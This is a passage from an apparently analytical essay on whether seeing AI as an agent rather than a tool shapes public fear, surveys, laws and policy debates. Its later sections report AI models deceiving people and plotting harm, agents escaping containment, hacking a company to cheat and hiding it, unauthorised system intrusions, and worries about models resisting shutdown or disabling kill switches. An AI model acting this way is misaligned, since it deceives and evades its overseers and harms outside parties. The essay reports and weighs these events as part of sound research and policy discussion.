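Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience did so only when participants had to guess how autonomous Corion was, which fits the idea that they were reacting to the autonomy they inferred. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news about AI could also explain the difference, because the third experiment took place after the release of ChatGPT, when people were reading different coverage.

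Sentience raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in another and left it unchanged in the last, so no single result is strong evidence.

In a meta-analysis of all four experiments, sentience had a larger average effect (0.90) than autonomy (0.70). But these averages combine seven outcomes, including how much of a mind people saw in Corion and how well they thought AI deserved to be treated, so they do not measure fear. The evidence that autonomy is more threatening than sentience comes from the individual experiments.

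### A large change in belief, a small change in fear

The largest experiment found the smallest effect of autonomy on perceived harm, 0.11. With an effect that size, if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who read about the autonomous Corion would rate AI as more harmful than the one who read about the other Corion about 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The average effect across the three experiments, weighted by sample size, is about 0.16, or roughly a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale.

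Real AI systems differ much less in perceived agency than the two Corions did in perceived autonomy. The AI systems in the survey by Ladak and colleagues were at most 17 points apart on a 100-point scale. In the first Corion experiment, a difference of 63 points raised perceived harm by about half a point. If the effect were proportional, a 17-point difference would raise perceived harm by about an eighth of a point.

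The experiments could still underestimate how much seeing AI as an agent affects people's fear of it. Participants rated Corion's autonomy, but they rated the harmfulness of AI in general, and someone could find one made-up assistant alarming and still see little reason to change their mind about all AI. Corion also used its freedom to read about the weather, and an assistant that copied itself to another computer to avoid being switched off might have frightened people more. However, the story about the unfair boss could have exaggerated the effect, because an autonomous assistant with a grievance may seem more dangerous than one without.

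Seeing AI as an agent could also raise fear in one way and lower it in another. Participants who imagined OmegaAI becoming more intelligent expected it to become both more dangerous and more trustworthy. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) considers a similar possibility for chatbots that give financial advice, where seeming human could affect perceived risk directly or by changing trust. If people trust a capable agent more, and trust makes them less afraid, that trust would partly offset the fear that comes from seeing the agent as more dangerous.

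The lack of an effect on support for bans is weaker evidence than it looks. In all four experiments, people who thought AI more harmful were also more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Even if this were entirely because fear makes people want bans, autonomy would have raised support by only about 0.06 standard deviations in the largest experiment. An effect that small would usually go undetected in a sample of 1,451 people.

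It is also unclear which aspect of Corion's autonomy people disliked. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* notes that some researchers use "autonomy" to mean a lack of user control, and others use it to mean a sophisticated mental capacity. Corion had both, since it could switch itself back on and chose its own goals. People might fear a lawnmower that restarts itself even if they don't think it wants anything. To find out which aspect matters, researchers could compare how people react to descriptions of two assistants, one that chooses its own goals but stays off when someone switches it off, and one that has no goals but keeps restarting.

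The results don't fit well with a strong version of the hypothesis, that seeing something as an agent automatically makes people afraid of it. Participants accepted that Corion ran its own life, but most hardly changed their view of AI. People live among other agents and usually fear only those that seem able and willing to hurt them.

### Threatening robots and unnerving computers

Earlier experiments with robots found broader effects. According to Pauketat and colleagues, *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) found that describing a robot as autonomous made people see more threat to human safety, resources (including jobs), identity and uniqueness. The description also increased support for halting robotics research, whereas Corion's autonomy had no detectable effect on support for bans.

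Psychologists call threats to things like jobs and safety "realistic", and threats to values or a group's distinctiveness "symbolic". Someone who doesn't fear being hurt by a robot may still dislike the idea that humans are no longer special. The questions in the Corion experiments did not separate the two kinds of threat, so they could have missed a change in one. People may also react more strongly to robots because robots have bodies and can knock someone over.

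Machines that seem to feel cause a different reaction. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, asked 45 people to read about a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray and rate how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt:

| Description of the computer | Average unease, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Normal, but much more powerful | 1.22 |
| Can plan ahead, control itself and act independently | 1.36 |
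| Can feel hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |

The computer that could plan was not significantly more unnerving than the normal one. In another experiment, people watched a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar, filmed either from behind, showing its wires, or from the front, showing its human-like face. Those who saw the face felt slightly more uneasy (1.77 against 1.32). They also thought Kaspar was more able to feel, but no more able to plan.

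These experiments were small, but later research supports the main result. In four online experiments, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) described robots to participants, who found those that could plan less eerie than those that could feel. *mind reading machines* reports a similar pattern across several such studies, and adds that people are also less willing to accept machines that can feel. But Appel and colleagues also found that robots that could plan were eerier than robots described as mere tools, so agency may cause some unease too. A machine doesn't always need a human-like body to seem eerie. In a study that Pauketat and colleagues cite, people found a complex AI eerie whether or not it had such a body, but a simple algorithm eerie only when it had one.

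Unease differs from fear of harm. A doll, for example, can be creepy without seeming dangerous. The experiments suggest that people find machines that feel unnerving and, to a much smaller extent, find machines that direct themselves threatening. A company that gives its chatbot an emotional personality may therefore make some users uncomfortable without making them think that AI will take over.

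Gray and Wegner think the unease comes from broken expectations, because people expect humans to have feelings and machines not to. In a third experiment, a man who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear made people more uneasy than a normal man did (2.88 against 1.88), but a man who could not plan or make goals did not. If they are right, unease about machines with feelings should fade as people get used to them. Gray and Wegner thought a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions might be unnerving, but many people now turn to such chatbots for company. However, users can still think that a chatbot that writes "I'm so happy for you" feels nothing, whereas participants read that the Delta-Cray really had emotions.

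### What surveys can explain

Surveys can show whether fear of AI is associated with policy views in the general population. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed AIMS survey responses collected from 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. They measured perceived risk with four questions, one about extinction and the others about harm to the respondent, Americans and future generations. Respondents were most worried about future generations (5.07 on a seven-point scale) and least worried about extinction (3.86, just below the neutral point).

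The researchers then tested what predicted support for slowing AI development and for banning AI that is sentient or smarter than humans. Each figure in the table is the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor when the other predictors stay the same.

| Predictor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
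| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | Not significant | Not significant |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support for restricting AI. With it included, the analysis explained 46 per cent of the differences in support for both slowing AI and bans, up from 28 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. As might be expected, people who think AI is dangerous want to restrict it. The analysis included no measure of how much of a mind people see in AI, so it can't show whether seeing AI as an agent contributes to their fear.

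Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk were again more likely to want it regulated, as were people who knew more about it. Unlike Bullock and colleagues, Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between support for regulation and trust in government or technology companies.

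The difference may be due to the questions each study asked. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", while Bullock and colleagues asked about slowdowns and bans. Someone who trusts AI companies might support safety rules but oppose stopping the companies' research.

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary policies. People preferred policies that put safety before innovation, especially if they saw AI's effects on society as unpredictable. But something can have unpredictable effects without being an agent, as a new trade agreement can. The researchers asked about society's future, not about whether a chatbot has intentions, so this result doesn't show that people fear AI because they cannot predict what an agent will do.

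None of these analyses relates how much of a mind people see in AI to how much they worry about extinction. Researchers could compare answers to the AIMS question about extinction with answers to the questions about agency and experience that Ladak and colleagues used, if the same people answered both. Even then, a correlation would not show which belief came first.

### Other reasons to fear AI

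Distrust of companies is one alternative explanation, because someone can worry about a company's carelessness or greed without having any view on whether its product has goals. In the AIMS survey, people who trusted AI companies less saw more risk in AI (the correlation between trust and perceived risk was −0.39). This accounts for about 15 per cent of the differences in perceived risk, whereas describing Corion as autonomous accounted for about 2 per cent in the first experiment. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the experiment shows cause and effect. In the survey, people who already feared AI may have come to distrust the companies that sell it.

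People can also worry about losing jobs to AI without seeing it as an agent. Weavers feared mechanical looms because the looms did their work. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation, though only among people who knew more about technology. Lundgren and Tallberg found no difference in support for regulation between occupations. They suggest that people across occupations worry about jobs, but the result could also mean that these worries have little effect on support.

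The evidence on how political views relate to support for restricting AI is mixed. Before accounting for perceived risk, Bullock and colleagues found slightly more support for bans among conservatives. Dreksler and colleagues found that Americans further to the right were less supportive of regulating AI systems with subjective experience, while more religious Americans were more supportive of regulating and banning them. In Europe, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal rules depended more on whether people thought current policy was adequate than directly on their ideology. But ideology seemed to matter more among people who saw AI mainly as a risk.

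Some people may fear AI because they are cautious about new technology in general. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 and found that concern about AI was related to how people weigh precaution against innovation, their trust in science, their gender and whether they had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. People who want proof of safety before any new product goes on sale will probably want it for AI too, whether they see AI as an agent or a tool.

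News coverage can also change people's views. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, but the evidence that they worried more about losing control of AI was inconclusive. In the AIMS survey, people with more exposure to AI saw slightly less risk in it, but the researchers counted both using AI and coming across stories about it as exposure, and the two could have opposite effects.

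The articles may also have changed how people talked about AI. Participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, and they used more human terms for the chatbot the second time. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, although its Bayes factor of about 2.7 is similar to one they call weak elsewhere. If the result holds up, fear may lead people to see AI as an agent, as well as the other way round, because people who read about AI escaping human control learn to picture it as something that wants to escape.

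### Loss of control and misuse

Seeing AI as an agent may affect what people fear about it more than how afraid they are. Someone who sees AI as a tool has little reason to worry that it will turn against them, but can still worry about a fraudster using it to imitate voices or a government using it to watch its citizens. Participants in the Corion experiments were asked whether AI may be harmful, but not how the harm would come about, so the same answer could reflect fear of the AI itself or of the people who use it.

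*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar division among 111 people with training or experience in AI, most of them academic researchers. Their beliefs fell into two groups, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Experts who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think people could always turn them off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Experts with the agent view expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

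This is the most direct evidence here that the tool view goes with less fear of losing control, but it has several weaknesses. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted replied. Field also counted the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated as part of the tool view, so the two were bound to go together to some extent. The experts also did not divide neatly into two camps, since 43 per cent thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, which means at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

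The experts' views also had more to do with what they think engineers will build than with how AI seems. An expert can see today's chatbots as tools and expect their successors to have goals. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Among experts who knew the term, 29 per cent thought AI would remain a tool, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Those who knew the term may have found the argument persuasive, or they may have studied it because they were already worried.

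Some of Field's respondents rejected the fear of rogue AI but still saw risks in AI. Asked about the biggest misconception, one wrote that the most pressing risk was not "evil AI destroying humanity" but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another pointed to slow damage to society, such as fake news, inequality and more military confrontation. These answers fit the idea that seeing AI as a tool removes the fear of rogue AI but leaves other fears in place, though Field quotes only some of the answers.

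Hou and colleagues tested part of this idea in an experiment. Overall, human-like wording had little or no effect on worry about losing control of AI, but the result was inconclusive for language models alone, which people are more likely to see as agents. They did not ask how much people worried about misuse, so they could not compare the two fears.

Researchers could describe the same assistant to some people as an agent and to others as a tool, then ask both groups how much they worry about it escaping control and about criminals using it. If the difference were as small as the one in the largest Corion experiment, they would need about 2,600 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Describing the assistant as a tool could increase worry about misuse, because a tool, unlike an agent, can't refuse to help a criminal.

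## Do policymakers see AI as an agent or as a tool, and does it matter?

There is very little direct evidence on whether policymakers see AI as an agent or a tool. Researchers have asked officials how AI will affect jobs and whether governments should regulate it, but apparently not whether officials think AI has goals or a mind. Laws and speeches are easier to find, but lawmakers choose their words for many reasons, only some of which reveal how they see AI.

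### Surveys of officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials from US counties, towns and cities, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and rose more among Republicans (43 to 68 per cent) than among Democrats (75 to 84 per cent).

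The researchers asked officials about 17 possible effects of AI. Most expected more surveillance (83 per cent) and more misinformation (69 per cent), both of which people can cause by using AI. The list did not include AI escaping human control, so officials who worried about that could not say so. Their answers are therefore only weak evidence that they see AI as a tool.

Democratic and Republican officials mostly had similar expectations about AI's effects but disagreed about policy. The policies they support therefore seem to depend more on their views about what governments should do than on their predictions about AI. How much they see AI as an agent might also make little difference to the laws they support, though nobody has tested this. More than half of the officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, so many may not have had a settled view.

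Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey of US officials on AI, which asked 690 local officials about uses such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. A future survey could ask officials the questions about agency and experience that Ladak and colleagues asked the public. Researchers could also test whether describing AI as an agent or as a tool changes officials' views. With about 500 officials, however, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the average effect of Corion's autonomy on the public's perception of harm.

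### Metaphors and wording

In *From tools to thieves* (2025), about 10 per cent of the metaphors that members of the public gave for AI compared it to a brain, 8 per cent to a robot and 5 per cent to a library. Others compared it to a tool, such as a calculator, or to a child.

Many of these metaphors don't fit either the agent view or the tool view. One person described a robot that "tries to think" but "has no feelings", which is agency without experience. Another described a child who is proud of its output. Counting how often lawmakers call AI a "robot" or a "tool" would therefore be a poor measure of what they believe. A better analysis would record separately whether a speaker attributes plans, feelings and responsibility to AI.

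Hou and colleagues asked participants a question similar to those lawmakers face, about who is responsible for an AI's mistake. In cases such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility. Human-like wording had little or no effect on these rankings. This is some evidence that a briefing paper about what AI "decides" won't lead lawmakers to blame the software instead of the company. But lawmakers may hear such language for years, and Hou and colleagues leave open whether it has a gradual effect.

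### What a law's wording can reveal

Lawmakers can call something a person without thinking that it has a mind. A corporation is a legal person in many contexts, which lets it own property and lets others sue it. Calling AI a person, or refusing to, could be a similar convenience. It could also express an intuition about what is alive, or a judgment based on evidence. Each would leave different signs:

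| Reason for the wording | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Intuition | Lawmakers talk about what AI is by nature, cite little evidence about particular systems, and would keep the wording whatever researchers found. |
| Legal convenience | They would accept any other wording that assigned rights and liability in the same way. |
| Considered judgment | They cite evidence of how AI systems behave, answer objections, and say what would change their minds. |

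A single law can have all three origins, because its sponsor may have one reason and the lawmakers who vote for it another.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026. The Tennessee bill changed in the legislature, so the sponsor's reasons can be separated from the final law.

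According to LegiList's page on *SB 837*, the original bill defined "life" as the condition that distinguishes animals from inorganic matter, including growth and reproduction. This is close to the distinction between animate and inanimate things that psychologists study in infants. Senator Mark Pody, a sponsor, said in a statement from Tennessee House Republicans (2026) that the bill would help separate man-made systems from "God-created life". But the Senate replaced the text with a single rule that a "person" in Tennessee law does not include AI, software or any type of machine. FastDemocracy lists the final votes as 26 to 6 and 93 to 2. Pody seems to have started from an intuition about life, but the legislature passed only the part with a clear legal use.

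Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from marrying, owning property, leading a company or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). Evans's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reports that the bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, supports it because he believes humans are made in the image of God and machines are not, and because he wants courts to find "the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

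The legal reason does not require declaring AI non-sentient. Ohio could make users and developers liable for harm without deciding whether AI can feel, just as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite even though the dog feels pain. If Claggett agreed to drop the declaration but keep the liability rules, this would suggest convenience was the main reason. But Claggett also said the bill tries to define what will "forever and always be non-sentient", which sounds more like an intuition. Claggett added that being able to speak would not make a donkey human, which is also an argument against treating language as proof of personhood.

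The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as software, machines or systems "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". The bill therefore recognises something like agency in AI but denies it experience, much as the public does in surveys. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University objected that this definition would also cover spellcheckers and satellite navigation. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' page on *House Bill 469*. In November, Trau reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) that the state still had no substantial AI rules.

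Oklahoma lawmaker Cody Maynard stated the tool view plainly, saying that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Maynard was responding to stories of people who wanted to marry AI companions and to confusion about whether AI is sentient. A lawmaker who sees AI as a tool can therefore write a bill to deny it personhood because other people see it as an agent. Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's bill by 94 to 2, but it stalled in the Senate, as HPPR reported in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

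These bills don't all come from religious conservatives. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) describes a Democrat's proposal to deny AI personhood and prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

Bills that deny AI legal personhood are also not independent evidence of how lawmakers think. The Regulatory Review found that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri share a list of 11 things that cannot be persons and use definitions copied from Utah. Washington's bill came three months after voters in one city gave a river legal rights, and it covers weather and astronomical objects as well as AI, so its sponsor may have been thinking mainly about rivers.

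None of the laws or bills that The Regulatory Review examined expires automatically or requires lawmakers to reconsider it as the science changes. The article contrasts the certainty of these measures with a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, in which AI researchers' median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. This is evidence against reading the declarations of nonsentience as considered judgments, but weaker evidence about laws like Tennessee's, which deny only personhood. Someone could think carefully about conscious AI and still conclude that it should not be a legal person, since most animals can feel and are not legal persons either. Lawmakers can also repeal a law that has no expiry date, though they may never do so.

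### Rules for products and for human-like chatbots

Other rules treat AI much like any other product or piece of equipment, and hold companies responsible for how they build and use it. In 2026, California's legislature passed a bill that would stop employers from disciplining or dismissing workers solely on the basis of an automated system's output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). The bill's title, the "No Robo Bosses Act", suggests that the system is an agent, but its rules apply to employers, who would need a human to corroborate the output. The title may help win votes without showing whether the bill's sponsors see AI as an agent.

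*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. A lawyer who sees ChatGPT as an agent could still bring this case, because a court can punish OpenAI but has no obvious way to punish ChatGPT. Treating AI as a product is therefore convenient for lawmakers whether they see it as an agent or a tool.

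Rules for human-like chatbots, by contrast, deal directly with how users see AI. From January 2027, New York will ban 12 kinds of unsafe feature in companion chatbots for children, including pretending to be human, as LaCasse explains in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California's companion chatbot law of 2025 requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. In December 2025, China's internet regulator drafted rules that would require companies offering "anthropomorphic" AI services to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to step in if users become dependent on it.

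The people who wrote these rules evidently think that some users will treat a chatbot as a person and that this can harm them. They could think this and still see the chatbot as a tool themselves. Researchers can also test this belief. The evidence that users become attached to chatbots is fairly good, although reminders that a chatbot is a machine seem to do little to prevent it. If lawmakers keep requiring reminders after better studies find them useless, they may be relying on their own intuition that anyone who knows a chatbot is a machine will stop treating it as a person.

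### Proposals for AI that acts on its own

Some proposals concern AI systems that might act against everyone's wishes, including their makers'. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a page from Representative Brad Sherman's office, draws the clearest contrast between agent and tool. It calls AI a powerful tool, but says the bill addresses the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives. The bill would fund research on how to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI.

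Sherman's office cites some evidence, including reports of AI models that deceived people and plotted murder in pursuit of a goal. But it also groups together properties that need not occur together. A program can copy itself without being aware of anything, as computer viruses do, and a chess computer can pursue a goal without ambition. The grouping fits the idea that people who see something as an agent infer that it has other traits as well. It could also be a cautious way to write a research programme when nobody knows which trait will appear first. The grouping would do harm if it led the programme to spend most of its money looking for self-awareness and little on self-replication.

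The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, relies less on such traits. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, first defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A second definition covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Neither definition requires a system to be conscious or have its own goals, so one that overthrew a government on its owner's orders would count.

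The proposal also responds to evidence about how AI behaves. When Sanders announced his plans, he cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Citing this incident makes the proposal look more like a considered judgment than instinctive fear, though politicians can also look for evidence to support a fear they already have.

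A definition based on capabilities has its own problems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban. If so, the bill, which has not become law, could affect far more products than its title suggests. People can debate this without discussing whether AI has a mind.

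British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for control of AI fits both views even more easily. In a November 2026 statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon improve itself without human direction. People want to keep control of cars and nuclear reactors too, so the word "control" doesn't show that Burnham sees AI as an agent. It would be more revealing to know whether the British government plans for accidents and misuse or for systems that resist correction.

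Whether policymakers see AI as an agent or as a tool matters most when engineers have to build the controls. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the office of Representative Ted Lieu, describes a bill that would require companies to be able to stop a model's operations and shut it down completely. A factory machine's stop button has to work when the machine breaks. If an AI system might try to prevent its own shutdown, as an agent with goals could, engineers also have to check that it can't disable the switch, copy itself elsewhere or persuade an operator to wait. A lawmaker who sees AI only as a tool might not think to require those tests, but taking the intentional stance would be enough to see the need for them.

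### The dispute over model welfare

AI companies also make policy, and in late 2026 two of them publicly disagreed about how people should treat their models. Anthropic announced in October that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models from 12 November. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He calls protecting model welfare "very dangerous", saying that telling models in training that their welfare matters would make them very hard to control (*Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, TechSpot, 2026).

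Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. It could support the ban without thinking that they probably suffer, since even a small chance of preventing suffering may justify a rule that doesn't affect most users. This would be a considered judgment, but it is hard to rule out other reasons when the rule affects so few users, such as wanting to look responsible or to keep disturbing conversations off its service. A rule that cost Anthropic a lot of money would be better evidence that it takes the possibility of suffering seriously.

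Suleyman's position combines parts of both views. He denies that AI can suffer, which fits the tool view, but his warning about control concerns a system that might act to protect itself, which fits the agent view. These positions are consistent because a model could learn from its training to resist shutdown without feeling anything. Microsoft has a commercial reason to deny that its products have interests, and Anthropic may benefit from appearing to care about its models, so neither company's statements reliably show what its leaders privately believe.

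The disagreement about consciousness may last a long time, but researchers can test the claim about control. They could train two copies of a model on the same material, teach only one that its welfare matters, and compare how often each resists correction or shutdown. If the copy taught about its welfare resisted more, Suleyman would have a strong argument against teaching models to value their own welfare. The argument against Anthropic's ban would be weaker, because the ban restricts what users do and a company could enforce it without telling its models anything about their welfare.

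## Does the psychology show that fear of AI, or calm about it, is mistaken?

People who argue about AI often attribute the other side's view to instinct. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) describes the fears of "very smart people" as a bias rooted in our evolved psychology. In 2023, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google and warned that AI might one day manipulate people. The Conversation then published a reply that blamed evolution for the habit of treating AI as human. Someone could dismiss calm about AI in the same way, as a habit of seeing every machine as a mere object.

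Psychologists can explain why people hold a belief about AI, but experiments on people can't show whether the belief is wrong.

### Berent's argument

Iris Berent's op-ed in the Los Angeles Times is more careful than most arguments of this kind. Berent accepts that AI threatens privacy, security, democracy and the economy, and wants governments to regulate it "aggressively". Her target is the fear that machines will acquire a will of their own and overthrow people. Her reasoning has five steps:

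1. People intuitively believe that minds are separate from matter.
2. A thinking machine conflicts with this belief, because its thinking plainly comes from silicon and metal.
3. People can't tolerate the conflict for long. They keep the belief and credit the machine with an immaterial mind and a will.
4. The mixture of matter and mind also frightens people. They mistake their own fear for a threat from the machine, and so expect it to rebel.
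5. Real AI is far too weak to rebel, so the fear is irrational.

### Are people natural dualists?

The first step is the claim that people think of mind and matter as entirely distinct, a psychological version of dualism. Berent says tests have confirmed this in all kinds of societies. Much of the evidence comes from questions about death. If people think that a dead woman can still love her family but can't feel hungry, they seem to imagine a mind that has left its body behind.

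In 2021, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues challenged this reading in *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, with evidence from six populations, including non-Western ones. Participants thought that knowledge and desires were more likely than bodily states to continue after death, but in every culture, most answers from most participants were not dualist. The researchers propose "intuitive materialism", the view that people assume by default that the mind stops when the body dies.

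Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues, in *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, asked 10,195 adults in 24 countries about a grandmother who had just died. Participants said whether she could still do six things:

| State | Participants who said it continues |
|---|---|
| Loving her grandson | 59% |
| Wanting to talk to him | 42% |
| Knowing his favourite food | 42% |
| Hearing his voice | 33% |
| Having a working brain | 11% |
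| Feeling hungry | 5% |

People on both sides can cite these results. Sixty-one per cent of participants thought at least one of the six states continued, but in 19 of the 24 countries the most common response was that all six stopped.

Berent's argument works only if dualism operates beneath people's stated beliefs, since she grants that most modern adults know that thought happens in the brain. If it does, many people who reject an afterlife should still say that the dead grandmother loves her grandson. But only about a quarter of those who rejected an afterlife thought that any state continued after death. Participants were also more likely to say that mental states continued than that bodily ones did, by about 43 percentage points among the most religious and 17 among the least religious, which suggests that people learn at least part of their dualism.

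Questions about death are an imperfect test of whether people are dualists, however. Someone can believe that mind and body are separate and that both end at death. Others may say "she still loves him" to comfort the bereaved. Dualism may still come easily to people, but it is doubtful that everyone starts from it.

Berent could drop this claim. The later steps of the argument require only the weaker claim that people expect thought, life and self-directed action to go together, which is easier to defend.

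### From conflict to fear

There is little sign that thinking machines cause the mental conflict in Berent's second and third steps. Adults seem comfortable explaining a robot's actions by what it wants, without thinking it is alive. If they resolved a conflict by attributing a full mind to machines, they should have attributed far more agency to AI than they did in the survey by Ladak and colleagues.

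The fourth step assumes that people confuse being unnerved by AI with being in danger from it. Experiments by Gray and Wegner and by Pauketat and colleagues suggest that feeling unnerved and perceiving danger have different causes. A capacity to feel made a computer unnerving, while autonomy made AI seem slightly more harmful. Agency therefore does increase fear of AI, but the effect looks too small to explain most of that fear.

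Berent also points out that people told stories about rebellious creations, such as the golem and Frankenstein's monster, long before computers existed. She concludes that the fear comes from the human mind rather than from AI. But storytellers need something to go wrong, so the famous stories are a biased sample. In the *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus has golden maidservants who help him walk, and they never rebel. Some stories about disasters don't involve a rebel either. In Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, an enchanted broom floods the house because it keeps fetching water as the apprentice ordered. People can worry about that broom without imagining that it has a will.

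The conclusion that the fear is irrational depends on the fifth step, because it is the only one about AI. Berent's evidence came from the AI of 2020. Siri listed McDonald's restaurants when someone asked for restaurants that were not McDonald's, and Berent thought a Tesla that could not avoid an unfamiliar obstacle was very unlikely to hijack itself.

Later events have weakened that step. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' computer systems without authorisation, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models were doing security exercises and had been told to attack a fictional target. Anthropic had also told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that they did. This is far from overthrowing humanity, but the models showed considerable initiative. The incidents also show why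 Siri's mistakes were weak evidence, since a system can fail at something easy and still be capable of something dangerous.

Berent concedes that the psychology does not prove a robot rebellion impossible. Without the fifth step, her argument explains the fear but gives no reason to think it mistaken.

### When does the origin of a belief count against it?

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from, but origins sometimes matter. Suppose someone believes it is three o'clock because a wall clock shows three, then learns that the clock stopped last week. The clock would have shown three at any hour, so it gives no reason to think it is three now. If the person's phone also shows three, the belief has support that doesn't depend on the clock.

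The origin of a belief therefore undermines it only if two conditions hold. The process that produced the belief would have done so whether or not the belief was true, and the person has no independent reason for it. The first condition can be written as a formula:

odds of danger, given the fear = odds beforehand × (chance of the fear if AI is dangerous ÷ chance of the fear if AI is safe)

Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent estimate that AI is dangerous, and people would fear AI 90 per cent of the time whether or not it was dangerous. The fraction is then 1, and learning that people are afraid leaves the estimate at 10 per cent. If people would fear AI only 60 per cent of the time when it was safe, but still 90 per cent when it was dangerous, the estimate rises to about 14 per cent. The estimate doesn't fall in either case. Even a perfect explanation of the fear only removes it as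 evidence of danger and doesn't show that AI is safe, just as a clock stopped at three doesn't show that it isn't three o'clock.

Fear of AI meets the first condition in part. People told stories about golems although there were none, so such stories can arise without any dangerous machines. But Hou and colleagues found that people's views also respond to what they read, although articles can persuade people of things that are false. The second condition fails for anyone who has an argument about how engineers train AI, or evidence of how it behaves. Those reasons have to be examined on their merits.

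The same reasoning applies to calm. Software doesn't look or move like a predator, so it probably wouldn't set off an inherited alarm however dangerous it was. People are also used to machines, such as kettles and lawnmowers, that never try to get around a restriction. For these reasons, they could feel calm about AI whether or not it was safe. If explaining a belief were enough to refute it, both fear and calm would be refuted, but they can't both be wrong about the same system.

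Knowing where a belief came from is still a reason to check it. Someone who readily sees intentions in things could ask whether the evidence that a system has goals would still convince them if an engineer described that evidence in technical terms, while a person inclined to see machines as tools could ask what the system would have to do to change their mind.

### Does the argument for risk need human motives?

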